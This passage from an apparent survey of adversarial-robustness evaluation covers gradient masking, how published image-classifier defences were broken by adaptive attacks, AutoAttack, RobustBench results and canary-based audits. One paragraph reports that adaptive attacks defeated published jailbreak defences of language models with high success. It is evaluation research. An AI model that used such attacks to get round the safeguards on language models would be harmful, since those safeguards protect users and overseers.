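The CVaR-trained network has practically no robustness to attack, but an evaluator who stopped after ten steps would think that CVaR training offered a reasonable compromise, with 6 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training and 9 points less robustness.

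The 8-point drop between 10 and 20 steps was a sign that the search hadn't finished. For the adversarially trained network, doubling the steps made a difference of only 1.4 points. But more steps alone might not have been enough, because the C&W attack reached zero with the same 20 steps. This suggests that the usual loss gave PGD poor gradients. The masking probably depends on details of the training, because PGD cut the accuracy of Robey and colleagues' own CVaR-trained network to 0.71%.

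### Two rounds of broken defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences. They circumvented the seven whose designs make gradients useless, six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

Some of the seven defences included a step with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation in the backward pass. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, their attack reduced accuracy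 from the reported 50% to 0%.

The defence's designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network on examples from a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to withstand a stronger one.

After 2018, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

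One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, deliberately disrupted gradients. In each layer it kept only the k largest outputs and set the rest to zero. A very small change in the input could alter which outputs were largest, so the loss was a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient on a plateau can't be used to predict the loss beyond the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

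Another defence looked effective because the original attacks optimised for the wrong goal. The defence added noise to each image and rejected it if the scores changed suspiciously, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than clean images. PGD tends to produce wrong answers with unusually high confidence, which the detector could spot. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could therefore have failed to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for perturbations that gave an image the same scores, under noise, as a clean image from another class. The detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to zero.

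Weak testing has also led to false confidence in the safety of language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two frontier models from 2026 and found that fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 5.0% and 8.5% of the time.

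### What AutoAttack combines

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give evaluators a strong standard test with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons.

1. **Auto-PGD with the usual loss** chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each cut it returns to the best point found so far.
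2. **Auto-PGD with a rescaled loss** divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give 2/4, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so large scores no longer hide the gradient. In practice, AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again trying nine targets.
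4. **Square Attack** uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so masking doesn't affect it directly.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Accuracy measured this way can be much lower than accuracy under the best single attack. If two attacks each fool a different 30% of images, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% under both.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. The first three of its four attacks use 100 steps per run, and an image that survives all four takes roughly as much computation as 10,700 forward passes. On a graphics processor that classifies 10,000 CIFAR-10 images a second, that is about one second per image, or just under three hours for 10,000 surviving images. Images on which an early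 attack succeeds take less time.

The public ranking RobustBench reports AutoAttack results but replaces them when someone finds a stronger attack. The table gives examples for the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model and rank | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
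| CIFAR-10, 16th (neural ODE) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 94th (k-winners-take-all) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first because that comparison uses its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. An attack that approximated this operation's gradient cut accuracy to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second.

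Examples made on the network that the neural ODE model was built from lowered that model's accuracy by another 7 points. The 94th model is a different version of k-winners-take-all from the one that fell to 0.16%. Most of the 94th model's further drop came from more restarts of Square Attack. AutoAttack is therefore open to the same criticism as PGD, which is why Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. In *RobustBench*, the ranking's organisers ask outside researchers for adaptive attacks so that new defences don't become specialised in surviving AutoAttack.

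Clean accuracy matters for comparison because the top robust models score below the best ordinary networks even without an attack, by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary networks reach 99.50% and 96.08% on these datasets, according to Bunzel.

### Checks that expose a weak search

Some test results are impossible if the search is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several, and most take little extra work to check.

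A many-step attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so it should find at least as many failures. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises the evaluation of a defence called Sabre, in which accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under a single gradient step. The defence failed after one line of its code was corrected. An evaluator should also keep adding steps until accuracy levels off, and the CVaR network's accuracy had not levelled off.

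With an unlimited budget, an attack should reduce accuracy to zero. At an ℓ∞ budget of half the range from black to white, the attacker can already turn every image into the same flat grey. The model gives only one answer for that grey image, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one defence's designers had used this budget on handwritten digits without reducing accuracy to zero. At smaller budgets, increasing the budget should produce clearly more failures.

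An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't, since a white-box attacker has strictly more information. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding failed this check. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Random search provides a similar check. If any of 100,000 random perturbations causes a failure on an image where PGD found none, PGD isn't working on that image.

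The evaluator can also test the attack on inputs known to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, slightly modify the defended network so that every image is certain to have one. If an attack finds none, it has missed one that exists. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed it.

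A search that fails any of these checks is weak, but one that passes them all may still be weak. For example, a planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published results for the noise-based detector, but they then evaded it every time.

### Auditing with canaries

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposes planting examples in the training data instead of modifying the finished network. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors insert known records, called canaries, to test how much a model reveals about its training data. The audit has four steps.

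1. Train a reference model on the original data. For each training image, calculate m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is the margin between the correct label and the runner-up and ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. This estimates the lowest margin an ℓ∞ attacker could reach.
2. Take the images with the lowest values, usually 1% of the training set, and change their labels to the runner-up.
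3. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep the canaries for which it learned the false label.
4. Run 20 steps of PGD on each of these, and count how often a perturbation within the budget brings back the original label.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training and two variants. TRADES explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and MART puts more weight on images the model gets wrong.

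| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Canaries are much easier to attack than ordinary images. With adversarial training, PGD restored 61% of the learned canaries using half the budget. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic failures.

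The 91% figure does not estimate how many ordinary images a better attack would fool. Each canary is an image with a deliberately false label, chosen because it was probably close to a decision boundary, and the attack moves the model back to the right answer. Correctly labelled images of the same class also push the model towards that answer. The comparison between defences is unreliable too, because each rate covers only the canaries that the model learned. Of all the canaries planted, the attack restored the right answer for 61% with adversarial training, 71% with MART and 63% with TRADES.

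The audit doesn't directly test the strength of the search either. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted failures are certain to exist, so an attack that finds none must be weak. But when PGD can't restore a canary, the canary may be robust or PGD may have missed the perturbation. The audit is more useful for studying the inputs on which a training method gives the least protection. It requires at least one new training run, so it evaluates the method rather than a model already in use.

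Jung and Szyller also applied the audit to two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. They found no perturbation inside a certified radius that restored the original label, which is consistent with the certificates.

### Is adaptive testing worth the cost?

One objection to adaptive testing is that it takes a lot of work and never ends. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Someone has to study each defence and work out which part of it matters. However, their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original defence papers and used only well-known tools.

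Evaluators can save effort by starting with the least demanding checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic test detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 cases known to have it, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be below two thirds. Evaluators can then run AutoAttack and reserve the specialised work for defences that pass both.

Computing time is a weaker reason to stop searching. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence does not become more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The attack on k-winners-take-all computes 2 million gradients per image. On the graphics processor described above, that would take about ten minutes per image, or about 70 days for all 10,000 test images. But an evaluator could attack 100 images in less than a day, which would be enough to refute a claim of 50% accuracy. If an attack needed centuries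 of computing, that would be a stronger reason to stop, but a defender would have to show that no faster attack exists.

Testing never ends, because failed attacks never prove that a model is robust. A certificate can prove robustness for a given image, but the certified CIFAR-10 network described earlier reached only 35.49% certified accuracy at this budget. Without a certificate, the defender should report accuracy under attack as an upper limit on robust accuracy and name the attacks used.

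An upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack becomes more informative as more people try to lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% for adversarial training in 2017, and RobustBench now lists their method at 44.04%, after years in which other researchers had good reason to attack it. By contrast, the adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all fell from 50.0% to 0.16% the year it was published.
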